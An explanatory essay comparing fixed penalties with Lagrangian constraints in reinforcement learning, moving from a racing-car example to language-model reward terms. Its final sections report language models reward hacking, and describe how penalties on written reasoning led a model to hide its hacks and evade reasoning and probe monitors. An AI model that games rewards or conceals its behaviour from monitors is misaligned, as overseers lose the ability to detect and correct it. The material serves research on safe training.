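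Clean driving covers 300 metres with one step of contact, and grinding along the wall covers 320 metres with twenty. Suppose the contact limit d is 5, the step size η is 0.01, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the agent always switches immediately to whichever behaviour earns more reward after the penalty. Grinding exceeds the limit by 15 steps, so each update adds 0.15 to λ. After eight updates λ is 1.2, above the break-even coefficient of 20/19 (about 1.05), so the agent starts to drive cleanly. Clean driving is 4 steps under the limit, so each update now subtracts 0.04. After four of these λ is 1.04 and the agent grinds again. It then keeps alternating between one round of grinding and three or four of clean driving.

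A penalty that starts at zero also gives a novice time to practise, as the schedules for walking robots do, but the time may be short. The novice in the example touches the wall for 50 steps, so each update adds 0.45 to λ. After five updates, λ is above 2 and the novice does better by parking. A parked car has no contact, so λ then falls by 0.05 per update, and after six more updates the novice does better by driving again. A fixed penalty of 3 would have kept the novice parked permanently. With a smaller η, the novice would get more practice before it first parked.

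### The best policy may be a mixture

If the car grinds in a fraction p of its drives and drives cleanly in the rest, it averages 1 + 19p steps of contact per drive. This reaches the limit of 5 when p is 4/19, about 21%. The average progress is then 304.2 metres, the most that any combination of the example's behaviours can achieve within the limit.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture, because the agent does best by always grinding when the penalty is below 20/19 and never grinding when it is above. At exactly 20/19, grinding, clean driving and every mixture of the two each earn about 298.9 points, so the agent has no reason to grind in 21% of its drives instead of all of them.

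The designer may not want the mixture either. The limit of 5 applies to average contact, and the agent meets it with one step of contact in about four drives out of five and twenty steps in the other. A designer who chose 5 to leave a margin above clean driving has unintentionally allowed some grinding. If the limit is 20, λ falls to zero and the agent always grinds. If the limit is 0.5, the best policy drives cleanly half the time and parks the other half. Only a limit of exactly 1 produces clean driving every time, whereas any fixed penalty between 1.05 and 300 does so once the agent can drive.

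Limiting average contact to ten steps also fails to produce the assertive driver from the earlier example, because choosing between timid and rough driving by coin toss still covers more ground. The designer needs a limit on individual races. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention constraints on the probability of exceeding a threshold and on the average of the worst outcomes in their Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If at most 5% of races could have more than ten steps of contact, the best choice among the three styles would be assertive driving in 95% of races and rough driving in the rest.

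### When the method finds the right answer

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. If a policy meets the limit, N(π) − d is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its progress. D(λ) is therefore at least as large as the best progress possible within the limit. The λ that minimizes D(λ) gives the tightest upper bound on that progress.

In the example, D(λ) is 320 − 15λ when grinding is better and 300 + 4λ when clean driving is better. It is smallest at λ = 20/19, where it equals the best mixture's progress of 304.2 metres. If the agent could not mix the two behaviours, it could make at most 300 metres of progress within the limit, and the bound would be 4.2 metres too high. This difference is called the duality gap, and strong duality means it is zero.

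In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that strong duality holds for constrained MDPs when rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof uses occupancy measures to show that for any two policies, there is a third whose totals are a weighted average of theirs. The best achievable progress is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning that relaxing the limit never brings increasing returns.

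A limit of zero contact breaks the second condition, because no policy has less than zero contact. The update rule then never lowers λ. In the example, even clean driving has one step of contact, so λ rises until the car parks.

The theorem covers all policies, including random ones, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues prove that the resulting gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in matching any policy's action probabilities. The guarantee is therefore weaker for agents that look further ahead, whose γ is closer to 1. They also note that in practice networks usually output only the average action and sometimes its spread. Such a network cannot represent an even choice between steering hard left and hard right, because its most likely action would be straight ahead.

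They tested a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding, with 99% probability, an unsafe bridge. The gap grew as they forced the agent to treat larger groups of squares alike, and with the largest groups it learned no successful policy. A gap can also appear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities of moving between states lie within a range, and the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value.

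Even with no gap, knowing the right λ may not be enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the remaining time as possible in the other. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place. But at the right multipliers, every policy earns the same penalized reward, including one that stays in a single place. At other multipliers, the policy with the highest penalized reward violates a time requirement.

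The designer therefore gets whichever policy the agent is using when training stops. In the racing example, this would be a car that always grinds or one that never does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the multipliers to the agent as an input and keep updating them after training, so that the agent keeps switching between behaviours. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs. A racing car controlled this way would grind in some races and make up for it in others.

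### Oscillating multipliers

A real agent needs time to change its behaviour after the multiplier λ changes. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the standard method on the three-place problem, the agent switched behaviour about 8,000 short runs after the multiplier passed the point where switching became the better choice. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so the agent strayed further from its limits.

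Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the standard update as integral control, meaning that it responds to the sum of past errors. If the agent has exceeded its limit for a long time, λ stays high for a while after the agent complies. They reduced the oscillation with PID control, which adds a term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the constrained quantity is rising.

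Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the agent's cost up or down, and reports less oscillation in simulation. *SGPC* (2026) keeps the multiplier but adds another constraint on how the policy may change.

A limit the agent cannot meet causes a worse failure. For the first 7.5 million steps of training, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing, the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1.

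### Searching for coefficients or setting limits

Roy and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find fixed penalties by trial and error. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven coefficients for each penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

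With the marker requirement alone, all seven coefficients met it, and several also gave good performance on the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations met both requirements and gave good performance on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. A finer grid might have included more solutions, but would have needed many more training runs.

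The multiplier method worked well when each requirement was imposed alone. With five at once, the agent met all of them but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and using that constraint's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. The agent then met all the requirements and reached the goal. Training took up to 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each agent in the penalty search, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms.

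Earlier safe-exploration benchmarks did not make this comparison either. In Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per thousand. Ray and colleagues found that adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm, PPO, cut the average excess over the limit to 2.6% of what it was without the constraint. The reward fell to 24% of its unconstrained level, and to zero for a four-legged robot. These reductions are relative to training with no penalty at all, rather than with a fixed penalty.

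Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compare multipliers with fixed penalties in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed penalties, chose the best penalty for each limit, and compared it with the standard multiplier update and with PID control. The study took 2,480 training runs. The table gives average results for a task in which a robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

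| Method | Reward, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Reward, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed penalty | 5.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Standard update | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| PID control | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |

The standard update did about as well as the best fixed penalty, without a search over 25 penalty values. At the tighter limit, PID control earned far more reward, but only because it broke the limit. But in a box-pushing task with a limit of 25, PID control was the only one of the three methods to stay within it, and it also earned the most reward. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID settings throughout, with the term for rising cost switched off, so better tuning might have helped.

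The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of method. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 roughly quadrupled the reward from the best fixed penalty in the goal task, but added only about 4% in a task where the robot moves in a circle. A designer who doesn't know how the limit affects reward in a given task may give up most of the reward for a small reduction in cost.

### The argument for constraints

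Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general, where a network often has to meet a limit on its size or rate of unsafe answers.

Ramirez and colleagues first argue that the right coefficient may not exist. Suppose we want to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.6. The solution is x ≈ 0.64. If we minimise cos(x) + c sin(x) instead, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. At c = 1, x = 0 and x = π/2 tie. The standard multiplier update also fails to converge to the solution, but Ramirez and colleagues found it with a damped update similar to PID control.

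Ramirez and colleagues also argue that coefficients are time-consuming to tune. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached it. The classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They accept that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the training time, much less than training again with another coefficient would add.

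Finally, they argue that a stated limit makes a team more accountable. If the team relaxes a limit from 1% unsafe answers to 2%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. Outsiders can also check the finished system against a stated limit.

### A robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a penalty for cheating in a small simulation. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, while the true objective is the number of pieces in the bin.

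An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each covered piece and 1 for carrying dirt when the episode ends, and subtracted twice the cost from the training reward. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. Both agents finished with the same sensor count, 23 out of a possible 24.

For this grid, Osei proves that over any episode

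increase in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + cost

because every piece that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip. If we subtract λ times the cost from both sides, the right-hand side becomes the pieces delivered plus (1 − λ) times the cost. At λ = 1, the penalised proxy therefore equals the true objective before discounting, and above 1 the agent loses by hiding dirt. Osei's coefficient of 2 is thus large enough, and the formula shows this without any training.

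Although Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, λ stayed at 2 throughout training and the agent had no limit to meet. The experiment is therefore evidence for a well-designed fixed penalty. Osei shows that a hard cap on the cost would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor count, but does not test one. The agent also learned from 20 demonstration episodes, which supplied half of each training batch, and it trained on a single layout.

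Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its reported cost was 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been carrying a piece of dirt at the end. Discounting may have contributed. The robot gains 1 point when it picks up dirt and loses 2 at the end of the episode if it hasn't delivered it. With γ = 0.95, the later loss counts for less than the gain if the end is at least 14 steps away. Shaping reward aside, picking up dirt could therefore increase the discounted return even if the robot never reached the bin.

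### The limit needs a measurement too

Osei's formula works because the cost covers every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt behind a piece of furniture, it could raise the sensor's count without adding to the cost, and neither a penalty nor a limit would stop the robot from doing so.

The loopholes in GT Sophy's rules on blame would have caused the same problem under a constraint. If the designers had limited blameworthy collisions to one per race, an agent that had found a loophole would have recorded none, λ would have fallen to zero, and the agent could have kept hitting opponents. A stricter limit would have made no difference.

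Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only shift the problem of specifying what we want. They reply that designers can learn a cost function from human judgements, just as they can learn a reward. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks more easily than goals do, though their experiments don't test this. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble another.

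An agent that meets its limit in training may also break it elsewhere, such as on a track with narrower corners. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that penalties don't solve the problem either.

### When a penalty is the better choice

Fixed penalties are simpler. The designer writes one reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it, and the task stays the same throughout training. With a multiplier, the agent must learn while its reward changes, and the designer must choose a step size and perhaps controller settings. If a few training runs are enough to find a good coefficient, a multiplier may not be worth adding.

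A penalty is also the right form when the designer accepts a trade-off. A limit of five steps treats the difference between four and five as unimportant but the difference between five and six as unacceptable. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements often have such a threshold, below which further reductions make no useful difference. But someone who wants smooth steering usually wants it smoother however smooth it already is, provided this doesn't add too much time. Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties may suit such preferences.

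A designer can also combine a fixed penalty with a constraint. In the racing example, a fixed penalty of 1.5 makes clean driving the best policy, so a limit of five steps has no effect and λ stays at zero. If the car moves to a track where grinding gains 60 metres instead of 20, the break-even coefficient rises to about 3.2 and the fixed penalty is no longer enough. If training continues there, λ will rise to around 1.7 to make up the difference, and average contact will stay close to five steps. The designer can also tell from the non-zero λ that the fixed penalty is too small for the new track.

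## Do language models exploit hand-written penalties and bonuses in the same way?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit hand-written reward terms much as racing agents do. In one experiment, a bonus for varied answers made a model write longer and longer answers and solve fewer problems. Like a wall penalty, a length penalty works only within a range of coefficients, but a single coefficient has to suit thousands of different problems. Language models also write out their reasoning, so a penalty can change what a model writes about a shortcut without stopping it from taking it.

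### Rewards for checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the question and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The model typically receives its whole reward at the end of the answer, and nearly all designers set γ to 1.

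In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. The model earns 1 point if its final answer matches the known one, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Designers then add terms for other things they care about. A reward with four common additions is

r = correct + w₁ × format − w₂ × length + w₃ × diversity − β × drift

Format is 1 if the answer follows a required layout, such as reasoning in one marked block and the result in another. Length is the number of tokens, here in thousands. Diversity measures how much the answer differs from the model's other answers to the same question. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. (Some algorithms subtract the drift term from the training objective instead of from each reward.)

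Yang and colleagues warn that each term added to the reward gives the model something new to exploit. A format checker can confirm that a reasoning block exists, but not that the reasoning is good. Rewards for intermediate steps can teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning.

A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, give its score for answer i as

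Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely.

Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, can cancel the effect of a coefficient's size. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are correct and differ only in length. Halving the length coefficient halves the differences between their rewards, but it also halves s, so the scores stay the same. Even a tiny length penalty therefore fully determines which of those answers become more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. The size of the coefficient matters only when some answers in the group are correct and others are not.

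### What a drift penalty prevents

Designers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide the probability of each answer under the new model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the new model's answers. The result is zero if the model hasn't changed.

For a single question with a reward of 1 or 0, the policy that best balances reward and drift multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the coefficient on the drift penalty. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, the best policy is right 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Behaviour changes smoothly with β, whereas the racing car switched suddenly from grinding to clean driving as the wall penalty rose. The difference arises because the drift penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities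 and increases steeply as the model stops giving answers it used to give.

The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. If the starting model takes a certain shortcut 1% of the time, and the shortcut passes the check, training raises its probability exactly as it would for an honest solution. At β = 0.1, a shortcut that the starting model takes once in a billion answers would still be rare after training, at about 2 in 100,000. A drift penalty therefore protects well against behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, but does little to prevent cheating that the model already does some of the time. Hu and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments, which removes this protection.

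### How much should a thousand tokens cost?

Longer reasoning gives a model room to correct itself, which can improve its accuracy on complex problems, but it also takes more computing time, and errors can accumulate. A length penalty sets how much reward the model loses for longer reasoning, and its workable range follows from the same inequalities as for the wall penalty. The numbers below are invented.

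| Problem | Way of answering | Tokens | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Guess | 100 | 10% |
| Ordinary | Brief reasoning | 1,000 | 78% |
| Ordinary | Rambling | 6,000 | 80% |
| Hard | Brief reasoning | 1,000 | 5% |
| Hard | Long reasoning | 10,000 | 50% |

Suppose the designer wants brief reasoning on the ordinary problem and long reasoning on the hard one. On the ordinary problem, rambling adds 2 percentage points of accuracy for 5,000 extra tokens, so it lowers the total reward when the penalty is above 0.004 per thousand tokens. On the hard problem, long reasoning adds 45 points for 9,000 extra tokens, so it raises the total reward as long as the penalty is below 0.05. Between 0.05 and about 0.76, the model reasons briefly about everything and fails most hard problems. Above 0.76, it guesses even on the ordinary problem.

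Rambling corresponds to grinding along the wall, and cutting the reasoning short corresponds to parking. The novice's difficulty also carries over. Early in training, long reasoning might solve the hard problem only 10% of the time. It then yields more expected reward than short reasoning only if the penalty coefficient is below about 0.0056, which shrinks the workable range to between 0.004 and 0.0056. As with the parked car, a model that has stopped reasoning at length gets no practice at it.

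The two cases differ because a parked car is useless on any track, while a short answer to an easy question is what the designer wants. A fall in average length therefore doesn't show whether the penalty has removed rambling or useful reasoning. If most questions are easy, average accuracy may hardly change either, so the designer has to check the hard questions separately. A language model also starts reinforcement learning able to write a sensible answer, because it has learned from a great deal of text, whereas an untrained driver mostly hits walls.

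Yang and colleagues describe several ways to control length without charging every token the same fixed price:

- ThinkPrune gives no reward to an answer above a length limit and tightens the limit from round to round, rather as designers of walking robots phase in their penalties.
- DAPO penalises only the part of an answer beyond a threshold, and by more the further it runs over.
- LCPO states a target length in the prompt and trains the model to respect it.
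- LEASH sets a target length and adjusts the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier.

A single token limit for all questions has the same problem as a single penalty per token. In the example, a limit of 10,000 tokens allows long reasoning on the hard problem but also rambling on the ordinary one, and a limit of 5,000 prevents both. A length target in the prompt could vary by question if someone knows in advance which ones are hard.

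Another option is to set γ slightly below 1, so that a correct answer earns less reward the longer it is. Yang and colleagues note that this option is largely unexplored. In the example, while long reasoning still has its early 10% success rate, discounting favors the right length on both problems if each thousand tokens removes between 0.5% and 7.4% of the reward. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for the plain penalty. The range is wider because discounting doesn't lower the reward for a wrong answer, so the many failed attempts at a hard problem aren't penalized for length. The squared-speed wall penalty helped the novice driver in a similar way. The drawback is that discounting doesn't discourage long answers to problems the model can't solve.

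### A bonus for different answers

Models trained only on correctness can settle on one way of solving problems and stop trying others. Hu and colleagues' method, DIVER, counters this with a diversity bonus. The model answers each question eight times. One measure of diversity compares the wording of each answer with that of the other seven. Another takes the share of the formulas in an answer that appear in none of the others. The new reward is

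r′ = r + λd

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the answer's diversity and λ is the coefficient.

When Hu and colleagues applied the bonus to every answer, answers became much longer and test accuracy fell severely, because the model could earn larger bonuses by writing more. Applying it only to wrong answers was also harmful. When they kept the bonus on every answer and added a length penalty, answers stopped growing, but accuracy stayed poor because a wrong answer could still earn reward by being unusual.

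Hu and colleagues derive the bonus from potential-based shaping, with diversity as the potential, and state a theorem that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem does not apply to the bonus they use, because they do not set the final potential to zero. The model therefore receives γᵀd, the discounted diversity of the finished answer, which is an ordinary diversity bonus and can change which answers are best.

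Two safeguards did the protective work. Hu and colleagues cap the bonus at an upper bound σ, and they pay it only when the answer is correct:

r′ = r + λ × min(d, σ) × I

Here I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of λ decreases gradually during training so that the model explores more at the start.

Capping the bonus does not by itself prevent exploitation on hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the largest possible bonus, λσ, is 0.1, and the model's usual approach solves a question 5% of the time and earns no bonus. If every answer can earn the bonus, an unusual approach that never works can earn 0.1, more than the usual approach's average of 0.05. The unusual approach earns nothing if the bonus is limited to correct answers.

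Paying the bonus only on success is not enough alone either. An approach that succeeds with probability p can earn an average total reward of up to p(1 + λσ). With λσ = 0.1, an unusual approach that succeeds 46% of the time can earn 0.506, slightly more than the 0.5 from a conventional approach that succeeds 50% of the time. The model could sacrifice up to an eleventh of its success rate (about 9%) without reducing its total reward. If the bonus could reach 1, it could sacrifice half.

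The condition also addresses a problem caused by the division by s in GRPO. If every answer can earn the bonus and all eight are wrong, diversity alone determines the scores, and reducing λ doesn't help because the division cancels it. With the condition, all eight rewards are zero, so the bonus has no effect on training. If all eight are correct, λ still cancels, but answers that have reached the cap receive equal rewards, so making them stranger doesn't increase their reward.

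A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with both safeguards and the two diversity measures combined, averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a similar version of GRPO without the bonus. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. The gains are modest, but the same bonus without the condition had made the model much worse.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

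A model that reasons in writing often mentions a shortcut before taking it. For example, it may write that it could read the expected outputs from the test file instead of solving the task. Developers can therefore use the reasoning to detect reward hacking, and they can penalise the reasoning as well as the behaviour.

Google reported such a case in October 2026, from a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in a series of forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

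| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and their number grew in line with the features of the solutions, to 1,260, then silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. The 61% drop is in words rather than hacks, so the model may also have mentioned its hacks in fewer or milder words.

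In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, which could have come from ordinary training on tasks that reward shortcuts.

A penalty for mentioning a hack acts on the model's report of its behaviour rather than on the behaviour itself. If a successful hack earns 1 point and mentioning it costs c, then a hack with a mention earns 1 − c and a silent hack earns 1. The silent hack earns more for every positive c, and once the model has stopped mentioning its hacks, a larger coefficient has no effect on them. The blame rules in GT Sophy's collision penalty failed for the same reason, since some collisions fell outside what they measured. The language model's gap was easier to find because the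 model only had to leave out some words.

Leaving a plan out of its written reasoning may hurt a model's performance when it needs to write the plan down to carry it out. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when motivated, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Baker and colleagues, in which light pressure on the reasoning could improve performance but aggressive penalties led models to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text. A weak penalty may therefore look safe in a short trial but cause concealment when it is applied for longer or made stronger.

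Google's rule is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative. This means giving up a signal that could help train the model.

### Penalising the model's internal representation of cheating

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried using such a signal in November 2026, but took it from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum of these numbers, that researchers fit to detect a concept such as cheating. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add the probe's output to the quantity that training minimises:

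L = R + λω

Here R is the loss on the task, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected reward. The term ω is the expected cost of the cheating that the probe detects:

ω = E[ρ(z₁) + γρ(z₂) + γ²ρ(z₃) + …]

where zₜ is the probe's score at token t and ρ converts the score into a cost of zero or more. In effect, each answer's reward falls by λ times its cost.

The coefficient has a break-even value here too. Suppose λ is 0.4, a hack always passes the tests, and the probe gives it a total penalty score of 1. The hack then earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so honest work earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. On a task the model can never solve honestly, hacking earns more until λ reaches 1. Fel and colleagues similarly caution that a finite λ does not guarantee that cheating stays below a chosen limit.

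In the experiments, the penalty reduced reward hacking without hurting performance on honest work, and the effect extended to another task. The model therefore did not merely hide its hacks from the probe, although it could have. Whether the probe still worked on the model afterwards depended on how the penalty was applied during training.

Training can treat the probe's score as a fixed number attached to each answer. It then reduces the penalty by making answers that score badly less likely, as with any other reward term. Training can instead adjust the model's activations directly so that the same answer gets a lower score. The penalty can then fall without any change in what the model writes, much as a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by dropping a few words.

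Across the settings Fel and colleagues studied, the original probe remained largely reliable when they did not allow these direct adjustments, but became much less reliable when they did, even though the hacking had been suppressed. Disallowing the adjustments does not fully protect the probe, because the activations still change as the model learns, and a model can learn to evade a probe with or without them.

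A probe can fail even when the model still contains the information. Fel and colleagues found that the concept can move to a different weighted sum of the activations, disappear from the layer the probe reads, or remain in a pattern that no weighted sum can detect. If the concept has only moved, fitting a new probe to the trained model solves the problem. Refitting restored monitoring in the reward-hacking experiments and in most of the others.

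They also tested a penalty on harmful answers in which the probe read a frozen copy of the model from before training, so training could not alter the activations it read. At the same level of usefulness, the trained model gave less harmful answers than models trained against continually updated probes, and its own activations remained easier to monitor.

These results weaken the case for never training against a monitor, but they don't remove Google's reason for caution about written reasoning. Researchers can fit a new probe only if they have known examples of cheating. They can get these from tasks where a separate check, such as hidden tests, exposes the cheating, but less easily from tasks where the monitor was the only check.
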